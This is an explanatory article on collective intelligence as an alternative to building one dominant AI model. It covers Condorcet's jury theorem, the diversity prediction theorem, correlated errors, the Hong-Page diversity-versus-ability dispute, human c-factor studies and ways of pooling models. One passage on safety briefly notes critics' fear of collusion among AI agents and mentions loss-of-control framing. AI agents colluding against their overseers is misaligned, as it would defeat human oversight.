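# Collective intelligence as an alternative to building one dominant AI model

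## What collective intelligence means, and what it is an alternative to

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group of people, animals, machines or a mixture of these to solve problems or make judgements, either by combining separate answers or by working together. Juries, ant colonies, research communities and financial markets are common examples. Biologists and social scientists have long studied the subject, and more recently some philosophers, computer scientists and governance researchers have brought it into a dispute about how AI should develop. Most large AI companies concentrate on one general-purpose model and try to make each version more capable than the last. Critics of this approach think it would do more for capability, safety and legitimacy to pool many different models, the judgement and resources of many nations and, in some versions, the abilities or interests of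 other species.

In this dispute, a model is usually a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters that its developer sets by training it on data. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. The word implies too much, and *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) describes agentic systems as giving only the impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it.

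Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many definitions. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses the term for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It measures artificial superintelligence (ASI) against a collective, reserving the term for a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in virtually every domain. It suggests tens of thousands of experts working for ten years as the benchmark.

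### Aggregation, collaboration and institutions

Groups can be intelligent in several ways, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. The simplest is aggregation, which combines answers that people or machines produced separately, for example by voting or averaging. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic statistical result. If n answers have independent random errors, each with variance σ², their average has an error variance of σ²/n. For example, averaging a hundred independent guesses, each with a standard error of 10 kilograms, reduces the standard error to one kilogram. The gain shrinks quickly when members make the same mistakes.

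Collaboration is different because the members influence one another while they work. Pilgrim and colleagues describe shoals of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dark water. Each fish senses the brightness of the water around it, swims faster in the light, and stays close to its neighbours. Together these habits turn the whole shoal towards the dark. In simulations of the behaviour, no single fish has any information about which way the darkness lies, so the shoal could not find it by averaging the fishes' estimates of the direction.

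In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) reserve the term "collective intelligence" for interacting groups and call aggregation "the wisdom of crowds", though they acknowledge that the literature disagrees about the boundary. A wider definition that covers both suits AI better, because designers use both votes among models and teams of agents. Cui and Yasseri also review research on a "c-factor", a general factor that predicts how well a group will do across many kinds of task. In that research, the factor correlated with members' social sensitivity and with how evenly they shared the conversation, but not strongly with the average or highest intelligence in the group.

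Institutions such as science, courts and markets allow collective intelligence to persist. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that an individual's memory lasts at most a lifetime, whereas a group whose members copy information from one another can keep it indefinitely. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy. It adds that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. The Collective Intelligence Project, an incubator for new ways of governing technology, uses the term "collective intelligence" mostly in this institutional sense, and counts capitalist markets and nation-state democracy as examples that people built and can remake.

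Better institutions and better members are partly substitutes. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) separates their effects experimentally. Its institutional changes alter who sees what, who checks it and how the common record changes, and so how private observations become shared information that the group can act on. The experiments compare each of these changes with a stronger model, or with the original model given the same number of calls. Institutions helped where the group had been failing to build a usable common record, but lost their value where the signals they carried were invalid.

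Groups also fail in ways of their own, through groupthink, free-riding and the growing difficulty of coordination. Ant colonies choose between nest sites better than single ants do when the sites are hard to tell apart, but worse when the difference is obvious, because the colony can amplify a few mistaken early assessments. *Superminds Test* (2026) excludes such failures from its definition, under which a group has collective intelligence only if its result is better than the best result any member achieves alone. This standard is demanding, because an average of the members' answers can be better than the typical member's answer and still worse than the best one. It is the right standard for a buyer who knows which model is best and could use that one, but a buyer who cannot tell in advance which model will be best on a given question has reason to accept less.

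### Single-model development

The usual alternative to pooling is single-model development, which means putting most effort into one general-purpose model and measuring progress by how that model scores alone. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), University of Pennsylvania philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo describe this as a habit throughout the field and argue that diverse teams of AI agents would be more likely to make deep discoveries.

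They trace the theoretical support for the habit to scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's performance improves predictably as its developer adds parameters, training data and computing power. A company that trusts such a law knows to train a larger model on more data, but it has no equally well-tested rule for how much a second, different model would add. Genewein and colleagues list "multi-agent scaling laws" among the research still to be done, and say it is unclear whether adding agents uses computing power more or less efficiently than enlarging a model.

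Benchmarks, the standardised tests used to compare AI systems, reinforce the habit. The Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark, for example, covers 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each score belongs to a single model. A company that tops a public leaderboard gains press coverage, investment, staff and customers. Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to build a model that can reach the top, and much weaker ones to build a model that is useful because its mistakes differ from those of other models.

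The evidence about the field's long-term aims is more mixed. Singer and Garzino Demo cite forecasters who estimate when "the" first AGI will arrive. They also cite alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They say researchers in that field mostly picture humans facing one powerful system. Their other example is the title of an OpenAI planning document, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, but a title is weak evidence that OpenAI expected only one system. Some researchers now expect a "patchwork AGI", in which general capability arises from a network of narrower agents. Genewein and colleagues, who work at a leading AI developer, list large collectives of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence.

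That DeepMind account still allows for a single model. Under its definition, a single ASI may consist of millions of instances running in parallel, and the extreme case of a well-coordinated collective is a set of copies of one base agent. Genewein and colleagues write that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, because it comes from giving one generalist model different prompts. Singer and Garzino Demo's description has therefore held up better as a claim about models than about agents.

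### One quantity or many abilities

Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what intelligence is. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) distinguish two views. Intelligence realism holds that intelligence is a single, universal capacity that researchers can measure in any system. Intelligence pluralism holds that there are many abilities, each bound to a context, and that no universal measure can capture them. Many people hold a mixture of the two. Researchers seldom state either view outright, so Oldenburg and colleagues infer their views from how they design tests and interpret the results.

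Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave realism its best-known formal expression in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ), with the sum running over every environment μ in a set E

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment (a situation with its own rules and rewards), and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. E contains every environment a computer could in principle simulate, and the weight w is larger for simpler ones. The formula gives each agent one number, whether the agent is a dolphin, a person or a program. Pluralists will object to the weights, which fix how much success in one environment makes up for failure in another, because they deny that any such exchange rate exists.

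One of their examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled. The same method would be disastrous in a forest, where obstacles force detours and landmarks are a better guide. A realist can reply that ants and humans have different approximate solutions to the same problem of planning a path under uncertainty. A pluralist would say that "path planning" is a description human observers impose afterwards on behaviours that have little in common. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism also has a problem, because if every strategy that suits its niche counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

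The two views lead to different policies. Realists tend to worry about one superintelligent system, so they favour licensing, universal safety standards agreed internationally, and rules that apply to a model because of its general capability, regardless of its use. Pluralists expect varied harms in varied settings, so they favour separate rules for each application and democratic participation in writing them. Oldenburg and colleagues offer the EU AI Act as a pluralist law because it sorts risks by context of use. But the Act is a hybrid, since it also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models it classes as posing systemic risk.

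Neither realism nor pluralism about intelligence settles whether to build one model or many. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter treats universal intelligence as the most suitable notion for thinking about superintelligence, but still allows that the end point could be a society of maximally intelligent individuals. Pluralism makes it harder to say that a group is more intelligent than its members, because the comparison needs a common scale. Evans and colleagues reject the idea of intelligence as a single quantity, yet they call the grain accounting system "functionally more intelligent" than its scribe. That comparison is defensible if it is about a specific task, such as keeping track of a city's grain, but claims about groups in general are much harder to check.

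### Four things that can be plural

People who call an AI system plural may mean any of four things. The system may have many agents, such as several running programs that share a task. It may use many models, each with parameters from its own training. Many developers, the companies or laboratories that train and own the models, may be involved. Or many people or nations may help decide what AI systems are for and what they may do.

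None of these guarantees the others. One company can train several quite different models, and a dozen companies can build products on the same open-weight model. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes competing open-source, public and private paths of development under centralised governance, including oversight bodies with subpoena power. Many organisations would build AI, while a few central bodies would set limits for all of them.

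Some cases are harder to classify:

| Case | Agents | Models | Developers | Deciders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture-of-experts model | One | One | One | One company |
| A thousand copies run by one company | Many | One | One | One company |
| Five rivals with similar models | Many | Five, but alike | Five | Five companies |
| One model governed by many states | One or many | One | One | Many states |

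Most leading language models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing mechanism sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, the "experts", while the rest stay idle. The experts are parts of one model, not separate advisers. The developer trains them all at once to reduce a single measure of error, and they share a common backbone. Singer and Garzino Demo conclude that they also share blind spots, and so lack the independent errors on which the benefits of diversity depend. This is an inference from the design, not a measurement, but the purpose of the design supports it, since Genewein and colleagues discuss mixture-of-experts as a way to reduce the energy and computing power that very large models need.

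Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are a subtler case. Evans and colleagues report that the steps written by models such as DeepSeek-R1 contain something like a debate between several viewpoints, a "society of thought", and that this structure accounts for the models' greater accuracy on hard tasks. They tested this by prompting and amplifying the debate. Singer and Garzino Demo doubt that one model can check itself in this way, because its internal critic will generally share any gap in its training data, such as missing information about a chemical interaction. Both claims can hold, since a debate inside one model may catch mistakes that the model has the knowledge to detect but miss those caused by what it never learned.

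A thousand copies of one model are plural only in the sense that they are separate agents, and one company can redirect them all or switch them off. They can still divide a job, search in parallel and pass on what they learn far faster than a human team could. Singer and Garzino Demo even count random variation and different prompts as real sources of diversity, since a copy told to reason as an economist will weigh a social crisis differently from one told to reason as a political theorist. This is in tension with their doubts about self-criticism. The most likely explanation is that copies are better at widening a search than at correcting an error they share. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much, if anything, uniform collectives gain.

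With five rival companies, ownership is spread out. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls the expected benefit "resilience via plurality": when institutions fail for unrelated reasons, no single shock topples all of them. For example, five companies can go bankrupt or suffer a breach at different times. But if they train similar models on similar data, they still form a monoculture. Their models may fail for the same reason on the same day, and a user who consults all five may get the same wrong answer from each. Actual markets may be even more concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* repeats an estimate by Tully and colleagues that three companies supplied 88% of the enterprise market for language model APIs by late 2025, though this covers only one part of the industry.

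Suppose a treaty gave forty states joint control of a single model. The governments might have a better claim than any company to decide its uses, and some might block a use that others would permit. But they would all still depend on one set of parameters, and if the model had a systematic error, voting would not remove it.

### Pooling models, nations and species

Proposals for collective intelligence in AI involve pooling models, nations or species, and they change different parts of this arrangement. Pooling models means using several models that differ in training or design, and having them vote, debate or divide the work. A single company could do this without giving up any control. Pooling nations means states sharing data, expertise, computing power or authority over AI, which changes who develops the systems and who decides about them. Pooling species has the least settled meaning.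 It can mean borrowing methods from animals, and *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) lists robot-control algorithms that engineers modelled on flocking birds, young honeybees and foraging ants. It can also mean learning what animals perceive and communicate, or giving weight to their interests in decisions they cannot take part in.

Supporters claim that such systems are more capable, safer and more legitimate than centralised ones. The Collective Intelligence Project has three similar goals, which are progress, safety and participation. In its view, each existing approach sacrifices one of them: market-led acceleration gives up safety, rule by a few trusted experts gives up participation, and resistance to new technology gives up progress. The project hopes that better institutions can secure all three, but this has not yet been achieved.

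Each claim needs its own comparison. Tests of performance should compare a team of models with one model that has the same computing budget, since extra computing power might otherwise explain the team's gain. Tests of safety should compare the team with a single system under strong control. Supporters of plurality fear a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, while their critics fear races between developers and collusion among agents. Legitimacy can mean a body's right to make decisions that bind others or the belief of the people affected that it has that right, and a council of many nations could have one without the other.

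## When a group is more accurate than its members

The belief that pooling judgments improves performance rests largely on a few mathematical results, most of them older than modern AI. These results apply to people and programs alike, but only if the judges meet certain conditions, and much of the dispute is about how often judges meet them.

### Majority votes

The French mathematician Condorcet published the oldest of these results, his jury theorem, in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two premises. The first, competence, is that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The second, independence, is that learning that one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. If both hold, the probability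 that the majority is right rises as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, for a total of 64.8%. A majority of eleven is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. When members are worse than chance, the group is less accurate than they are. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right only about 25% of the time.

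Adding members can also make a group less accurate when they differ in ability. An expert who is right 90% of the time would do better alone than on a committee with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, because a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. The colleagues can outvote the expert even though their agreement is much weaker evidence than the expert's opinion. It would take about forty independent voters as accurate as the colleagues to match the expert. But relying on the expert requires knowing who the expert is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the people who design committees may not know, and that a proxy such as a university education can mislead them.

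A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't guarantee that their votes are independent, because they may still have heard the same lying witness or learned the same faulty method. Common causes like these usually make voters right or wrong together. A more plausible assumption is that votes are independent given the shared evidence, but this makes the competence premise harder to defend, because voters would then have to do better than chance even when the evidence is misleading.

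Dietrich and Spiekermann's version of the theorem relaxes the competence premise instead. Voters may do worse than chance on some questions, as long as they beat chance by any given amount at least as often as they fall short of it by that amount. Larger groups are still more reliable, but they no longer approach certainty. Suppose the evidence is helpful in 75% of cases, where each voter is right 70% of the time, and misleading in the other 25%, where each is right 30% of the time. Each voter is then right 60% of the time overall. The majority is right 64.2% of the time with three voters and about 71% with eleven, but it can't exceed 75% with any number of voters, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong in the misleading cases.

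### Averages

Groups that estimate a quantity can average their guesses instead of voting. The relevant result is the diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page popularised:

(c − t)² = average of (gᵢ − t)² − average of (gᵢ − c)²

The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses. To prove this, let t be the true value, gᵢ the guess of member i, and c the average guess. Each member's error, gᵢ − t, is the sum of gᵢ − c and c − t. Squaring this sum and averaging over the members gives the result, because deviations from an average sum to zero and so the cross term disappears. The result holds whether or not the members are competent or their guesses are independent.

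Suppose three people guess the weight of a 100-kilogram animal as 80, 100 and 135 kilograms. The average guess is 105, which has a squared error of 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 0 and 1,225, which average 541.7. Subtracting the variance of the guesses, 516.7, from 541.7 gives 25, the squared error of the average guess.

Since a variance cannot be negative, the squared error of the group's average is never larger than the average squared error of its members, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. But the theorem does not guarantee that the group will beat its best member. The group was less accurate than the person who guessed 100, the correct answer.

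More diverse guesses do not necessarily make a group more accurate, because changing a guess changes both terms on the right. If the third person had guessed 165, the variance would have risen from 516.7 to 1,316.7, but the average squared error would have risen from 541.7 to 1,541.7, and the group's squared error would have risen from 25 to 225. The diversity prediction theorem's guarantee is useful to anyone who cannot pick out the best guesser in advance, so *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) is too harsh in calling the theorem empty. But the theorem is an identity, and it does not show that recruiting for diversity improves accuracy. A new member helps by making errors that offset the others' errors.

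The type of task matters too. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier studies found diversity matters more than individual ability when people estimate a quantity, while the reverse tends to hold for difficult technical or mathematical problems. This is probably because averaging estimates lets overestimates and underestimates cancel, but incorrect proofs can't be averaged into a correct one.

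### What correlated errors cost

A simple formula gives the price of shared mistakes. Suppose n members estimate a quantity, and each member's error has a mean of zero and a variance of σ². Let r be the correlation between any two members' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The variance of the average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ², divided by n²:

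variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m fully independent members would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number, the number of independent members that would be as informative as the actual group:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | 3 members | 10 members | 100 members | Limit |
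|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

As the group grows, its effective number approaches 1/r. With r = 0.5, a group of any size is worth no more than two independent members. Three members with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than a million with a correlation of 0.5, so a large group can often gain more by finding members who err differently than by growing. Negative correlation is better still, though rare. Two members with r = −0.5 are worth four independent ones, because one tends to guess too high when the other guesses too low.

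The formula assumes that all members are equally accurate and equally correlated, and that they share no bias. If every member overestimates by 10 kilograms on average, so will the group, whatever the value of r.

Yes-or-no questions have a similar ceiling. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, represent each model's chance of error as a mixture of a difficulty common to all the models and noise particular to each. If every model has accuracy α, and ρ is the correlation that the common difficulty produces between the models' underlying scores, the error rate of the group cannot fall below

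Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With α = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, this floor is about 36%. An unlimited supply of such models would be right about 64% of the time, slightly less often than three independent voters of the same quality.

Turkmen and colleagues also prove that if models make independent errors and a user can consult only a fixed number of them, the best choice is the most accurate ones. Replacing one of these with a less accurate but different model can help only when the more accurate models share errors. The researchers report that language models' errors are usually strongly correlated.

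### Diversity against ability

A more ambitious claim is that diversity can matter more than skill. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) compared teams of the best individual performers with teams drawn at random from the same pool, and summarised their result as "diversity trumps ability". The result is now a standard argument for diverse teams and for democracy, and Singer and Garzino Demo use it to argue for diverse teams of AI agents.

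In the simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent is an ordered list of three step lengths, such as (1, 4, 11). It checks the points that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its three steps reaches one. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none can find a higher value. Step lengths of up to 20 allow 6,840 different agents. Over 50 trials, the ten agents that did best alone averaged 93.5 as a team, while ten random agents averaged 96.1.

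The best agents did worse together because they tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in the same places. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* calls this "expert homogeneity" and distinguishes it from the advantage that a varied team has in exploring more ground. The random teams' members were also almost as skilled as the best agents. In one run with step lengths of up to 12, the best single agent scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The gap between the two kinds of team narrowed when each had twenty members, because the top twenty agents were more varied than the top ten. With the same step lengths, the larger random teams averaged 94.7 and the larger teams of best agents averaged 93.8.

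Hong and Page also proved a theorem. It concerns a finite set of solutions, exactly one of which has the highest value, and a pool of different types of problem solver. All the solvers face the same distribution of starting points, and every solution has some chance of being the start. The theorem has these further conditions:

- A solver never finishes at a worse solution than it started from, and does not move again once it has stopped.
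- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool would move away from it.
- One solver has a higher average score than any other.
- A team gets stuck only at a solution where every member would get stuck.
- Each draw from the pool is independent, every type of solver has some chance of selection, and the same type can come up repeatedly.

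Under these conditions, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N the larger, such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the N₁ best out of N drawn solvers. The proof first shows that a large enough random team will include every type of solver, so someone can always improve on a solution that is not optimal. It then shows that if N is very large, the draw will contain at least N₁ copies of the single best solver, so the "best" team consists entirely of these copies and gets stuck wherever one of them would.

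In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found an error in the theorem. If two solutions have equal values, a team of solvers can keep switching between them without ever reaching the best solution, even though all the theorem's conditions hold. Assuming no two solutions have the same value fixes the theorem.

Her main complaint was that the repaired theorem is trivial. She illustrated it with six types of solver, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce at least one solver of every type. Ten thousand throws will produce so many copies of the best type that the fifty best solvers are all identical. A team with all six types unsurprisingly beats fifty copies of one of them, and the comparison has little to do with hiring, since an employer cannot clone the best applicant.

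Thompson reproduced the simulation but denied that diversity explained its results. The teams she assembled to be as diverse as possible on Hong and Page's own measure all did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the experiment illustrates the familiar fact that randomness often helps algorithms. She also showed that the theorem does not describe the simulation, because all the simulated agents are likely to get stuck at some of the same points.

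Every theorem's conclusion is contained in its premises, so a defender can fairly say that triviality alone is not an error. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), a reply by Daniel Kuehn, calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity and says she fails to appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. His description of her criticisms seems wrong for the counterexample, which is correct. Kuehn also sees considerable value in her discussion of randomness.

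Daniel Singer took up that point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), defending diversity as the explanation and arguing that the dispute shows a need for a clearer definition of functional diversity. The simulation measures diversity poorly because it compares agents position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though they use the same three steps. Ten agents could get the maximum score using only ten of the twenty possible step lengths, whereas ten random agents use about sixteen on average. A team can therefore be maximally diverse on this measure and still search less widely than a random team. This makes Thompson's experiment clearer evidence against the measure than against diversity.

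Later work has narrowed the result. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, varied how random the values on the circle were and found that the result depends on this randomness. In the original version, neighbouring points have unrelated values, so an agent that does well on one circle learns nothing that helps it on the next. Ordinary expertise usually carries over, as when a good engineer applies past experience to a new bridge. Holman, Berger and colleagues, in *Diversity and Democracy*, also object to treating the model's best performers as experts. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* uses a similar framework that excludes clones and reaches the opposite conclusion, that ability trumps diversity.

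The objection about clones is weaker for AI than for hiring, because a company can run fifty copies of its best model. But the theorem also requires that fifty copies do no better than one. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies can produce different attempts at the same problem. This leaves Singer and Garzino Demo with a more modest argument than "diversity trumps ability". Different models should help most when the candidates are all fairly capable, the strongest ones get stuck in the same places, and the team can recognise a better answer when a member finds it.

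### When less communication helps

A diverse group can lose its diversity as members learn from one another. Singer and Garzino Demo give the example of peptic ulcers, which doctors once attributed mainly to excess stomach acid. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacterial infection as the cause, and research on that possibility nearly stopped. A few dissenters persisted, and in the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren produced the evidence that vindicated the bacterial explanation.

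The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In the basic model, scientists choose repeatedly between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is in fact slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever treatment looks better to them, shares the results with certain colleagues, and updates their beliefs based on all the results they see.

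If every scientist sees every result, an unlucky run of early results can persuade the whole community to drop the new treatment, and no one then collects the data that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears only from two neighbours, the unlucky run discourages fewer people, and the others continue testing. Sparsely connected communities were therefore more likely to settle on the better treatment, though they took longer to do so.

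Zollman found that stubborn initial beliefs could have the same benefit, but that combining them with limited communication could keep the community divided indefinitely. He concluded that diversity should last long enough for the evidence to come in, and then give way to agreement. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that the benefit of limited communication disappears under many other settings of the model. It is strongest when the two options are hard to tell apart and the community collects little data. When evidence is plentiful, sharing it freely is usually better.

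Other simulations suggest that the kind of diversity also matters. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) found it best to mix agents with different abilities but place agents with similar knowledge near one another. Clusters that each keep their own knowledge preserve variety across the network, which helps in the long run. *Better than best* (Wu, 2024) found that agents who adopt a randomly chosen solution better than their own can outperform agents who always copy the best one available. Copying the best makes sense for each agent, but it can lead the whole group to converge on one solution too early.

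### Experiments with human groups

The agents in these models do not misunderstand, resent or defer to one another, and real teams show much weaker effects. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined many earlier studies and found average correlations that were positive but below 0.1. Diversity can still have large effects in particular settings, but these results are poor support for a general rule that diverse teams perform better. On group size, *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may be a poor choice for complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is correct.

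The best-known evidence for the c-factor, the general factor in group performance, comes from Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They looked for a group counterpart to general intelligence, the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation over limited resources. Each group then played draughts against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of varying sizes and used an architectural design problem as the final task.

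In the first study, the c-factor, or c, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores across the tasks, and the next factor accounted for 18%. The second study gave similar figures. In the first study, c also predicted how well a group played draughts, with a correlation of 0.52.

Across the two studies, c correlated at only 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members and 0.19 with that of its most intelligent member. It correlated at 0.26 with social sensitivity, measured by a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women scored higher, which the researchers attributed largely to women's higher scores on the eyes test. The link between c and evenly shared conversation is also a correlation, because the experimenters did not assign groups to talk more or less equally.

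Other researchers have disputed both the factor and its causes. Credé and Howardson (2017), in a comment on the original paper, reanalysed the evidence and argued that it gave little support for a general factor. They suggested that low effort by some groups could have inflated the correlations between tasks. Bates and Gupta, in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017), ran three studies with 312 people and found a group factor, but members' individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no support for the claims about turn-taking or the number of women.

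*Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) then pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found a robust general factor, c, and concluded that how a group worked together predicted c better than the skill of individual members did. This is the largest body of evidence on the question, though the team included Woolley and Thomas Malone, who had worked on the 2010 paper. A common factor now looks fairly well supported, but the role of individual intelligence is less certain. A high c also does not show that a group would beat its best member.

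## Whether teams of models do better than one model

Singer and Garzino Demo begin their case for teams of AI agents by observing that hard problems have many solutions that look promising but don't work. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones will fail. A researcher or model working alone searches where its training suggests and sometimes gets stuck. Another with different training may not get stuck in the same place.

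They conclude that diverse groups search more widely. For example, Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images revealed constraints on the structure of DNA, and James Watson and Francis Crick, who had different theoretical tools, used these to work out the double helix. Diverse groups also take longer to settle on an answer, which leaves time to gather evidence for an unpopular idea, such as the bacterial theory of ulcers.

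Singer and Garzino Demo also claim that groups can split caution and boldness between different people. People who prize accuracy stay close to established results, people who take creative leaps are often wrong, and few people do both well. Some critics argue that a language model trained on the evidence of the late nineteenth century would have judged powered flight impossible. Singer and Garzino Demo reply that most human experts thought so too. In their view, the Wright brothers succeeded because the engineering community let a few people pursue an unlikely idea while the rest stayed cautious.

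They argue that these advantages come from the structure of difficult problems and don't depend on anything specifically human. Disagreement should also cause fewer problems among models. Human teams with different methods and assumptions lose time to misunderstanding and personal tension, whereas models have no working relationships to strain. A company can also run many lines of inquiry in parallel for the price of the computing power.

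The argument is more convincing about science than about AI teams. Its examples are all famous discoveries, so they leave out communities that pursued many approaches and found nothing. The discoveries also took years, while most experiments on AI teams use short questions with known answers. The premise about the drawbacks of disagreement is easier to test, and experiments on pairs of models count against it.

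Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make agents differ. The easiest is sampling, which relies on random variation between copies of one model. A setting called temperature controls how often a copy picks an unlikely next token (a word or part of a word), and at a high temperature one copy may avoid a mistake that another makes. Developers can also use prompts to give each copy a different perspective. The third way, which produces the deepest differences, is to vary the models' training or architecture. A model trained mainly on legal texts will relate concepts differently from one trained on biology, and a system that combines a neural network with formal logic should avoid some errors that ordinary language models make.

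One proposal describes three ways to organise a team of models. In a flat team, a few agents vote on a question or criticise one another's proposals. In a hierarchy, a lead agent splits a large job into parts, gives them to specialists and combines the results. In an ecosystem, separate groups pursue their own goals, publish results to a shared database, and try to replicate one another's findings without seeing how the first group reached them. Ecosystems suit bold ideas best, because a cautious lead agent in a hierarchy might drop a strange hypothesis before anyone had developed it. The available comparisons with single agents mostly use flat teams and small hierarchies, so they don't test this claim about ecosystems.

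### Arguments from history and from learning theory

Evans and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from history, arguing that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation rather than from better individual minds. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy put some of this social intelligence into institutions that outlast their members. Language models learn from the resulting record, and Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from societies of people and agents.

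The history supports a weaker conclusion. The claim about primates draws on Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which links larger groups to a larger neocortex, so individual brains changed along with social organisation. Language models also fit the argument poorly, because if one model can absorb much of what a civilisation has written, a single system can benefit from a society without being made up of many agents.

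Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a mathematical case. They compare a single model with a system that sends each question to one of K specialists. The single model must use one set of parameters for every task. If the best parameters differ from task to task, it ends up with a compromise. In their approximation, the specialists' error divided by the single model's error is

K × N^(1/D − 1/d)

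Here N is the number of training examples, D is the dimension of the input space (roughly, how many numbers it takes to describe an input), and d is the dimension of the most complex specialist task. Because d is assumed to be much smaller than D, the exponent is negative, so the specialists have lower error than the single model when there is enough data. For example, with ten specialists, D = 20 and d = 5, the specialists' error is about 26% higher than the single model's after a million training examples and about 55% lower after a billion.

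The result holds only if the router almost always chooses the right specialist. It also assumes that each specialist can use the simpler structure of its own task, while the single model must learn the entire input space. Large neural networks can often learn such structure from data, so the formula probably exaggerates the single model's disadvantage.

### Ways of pooling models

Routing picks one model to answer each question. *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (Feng, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to choose it. The developer has each candidate model answer a set of training questions, scores the answers with a rule, and trains another model, the router, to predict which candidate will do best on a given question. The candidates never communicate, so the system cannot solve a problem that none of them can solve alone.

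Voting takes the most common answer from several models or from several attempts by one model. Researchers call the second method self-consistency. Voting works best when a program can easily tell whether two answers agree, as with multiple-choice questions.

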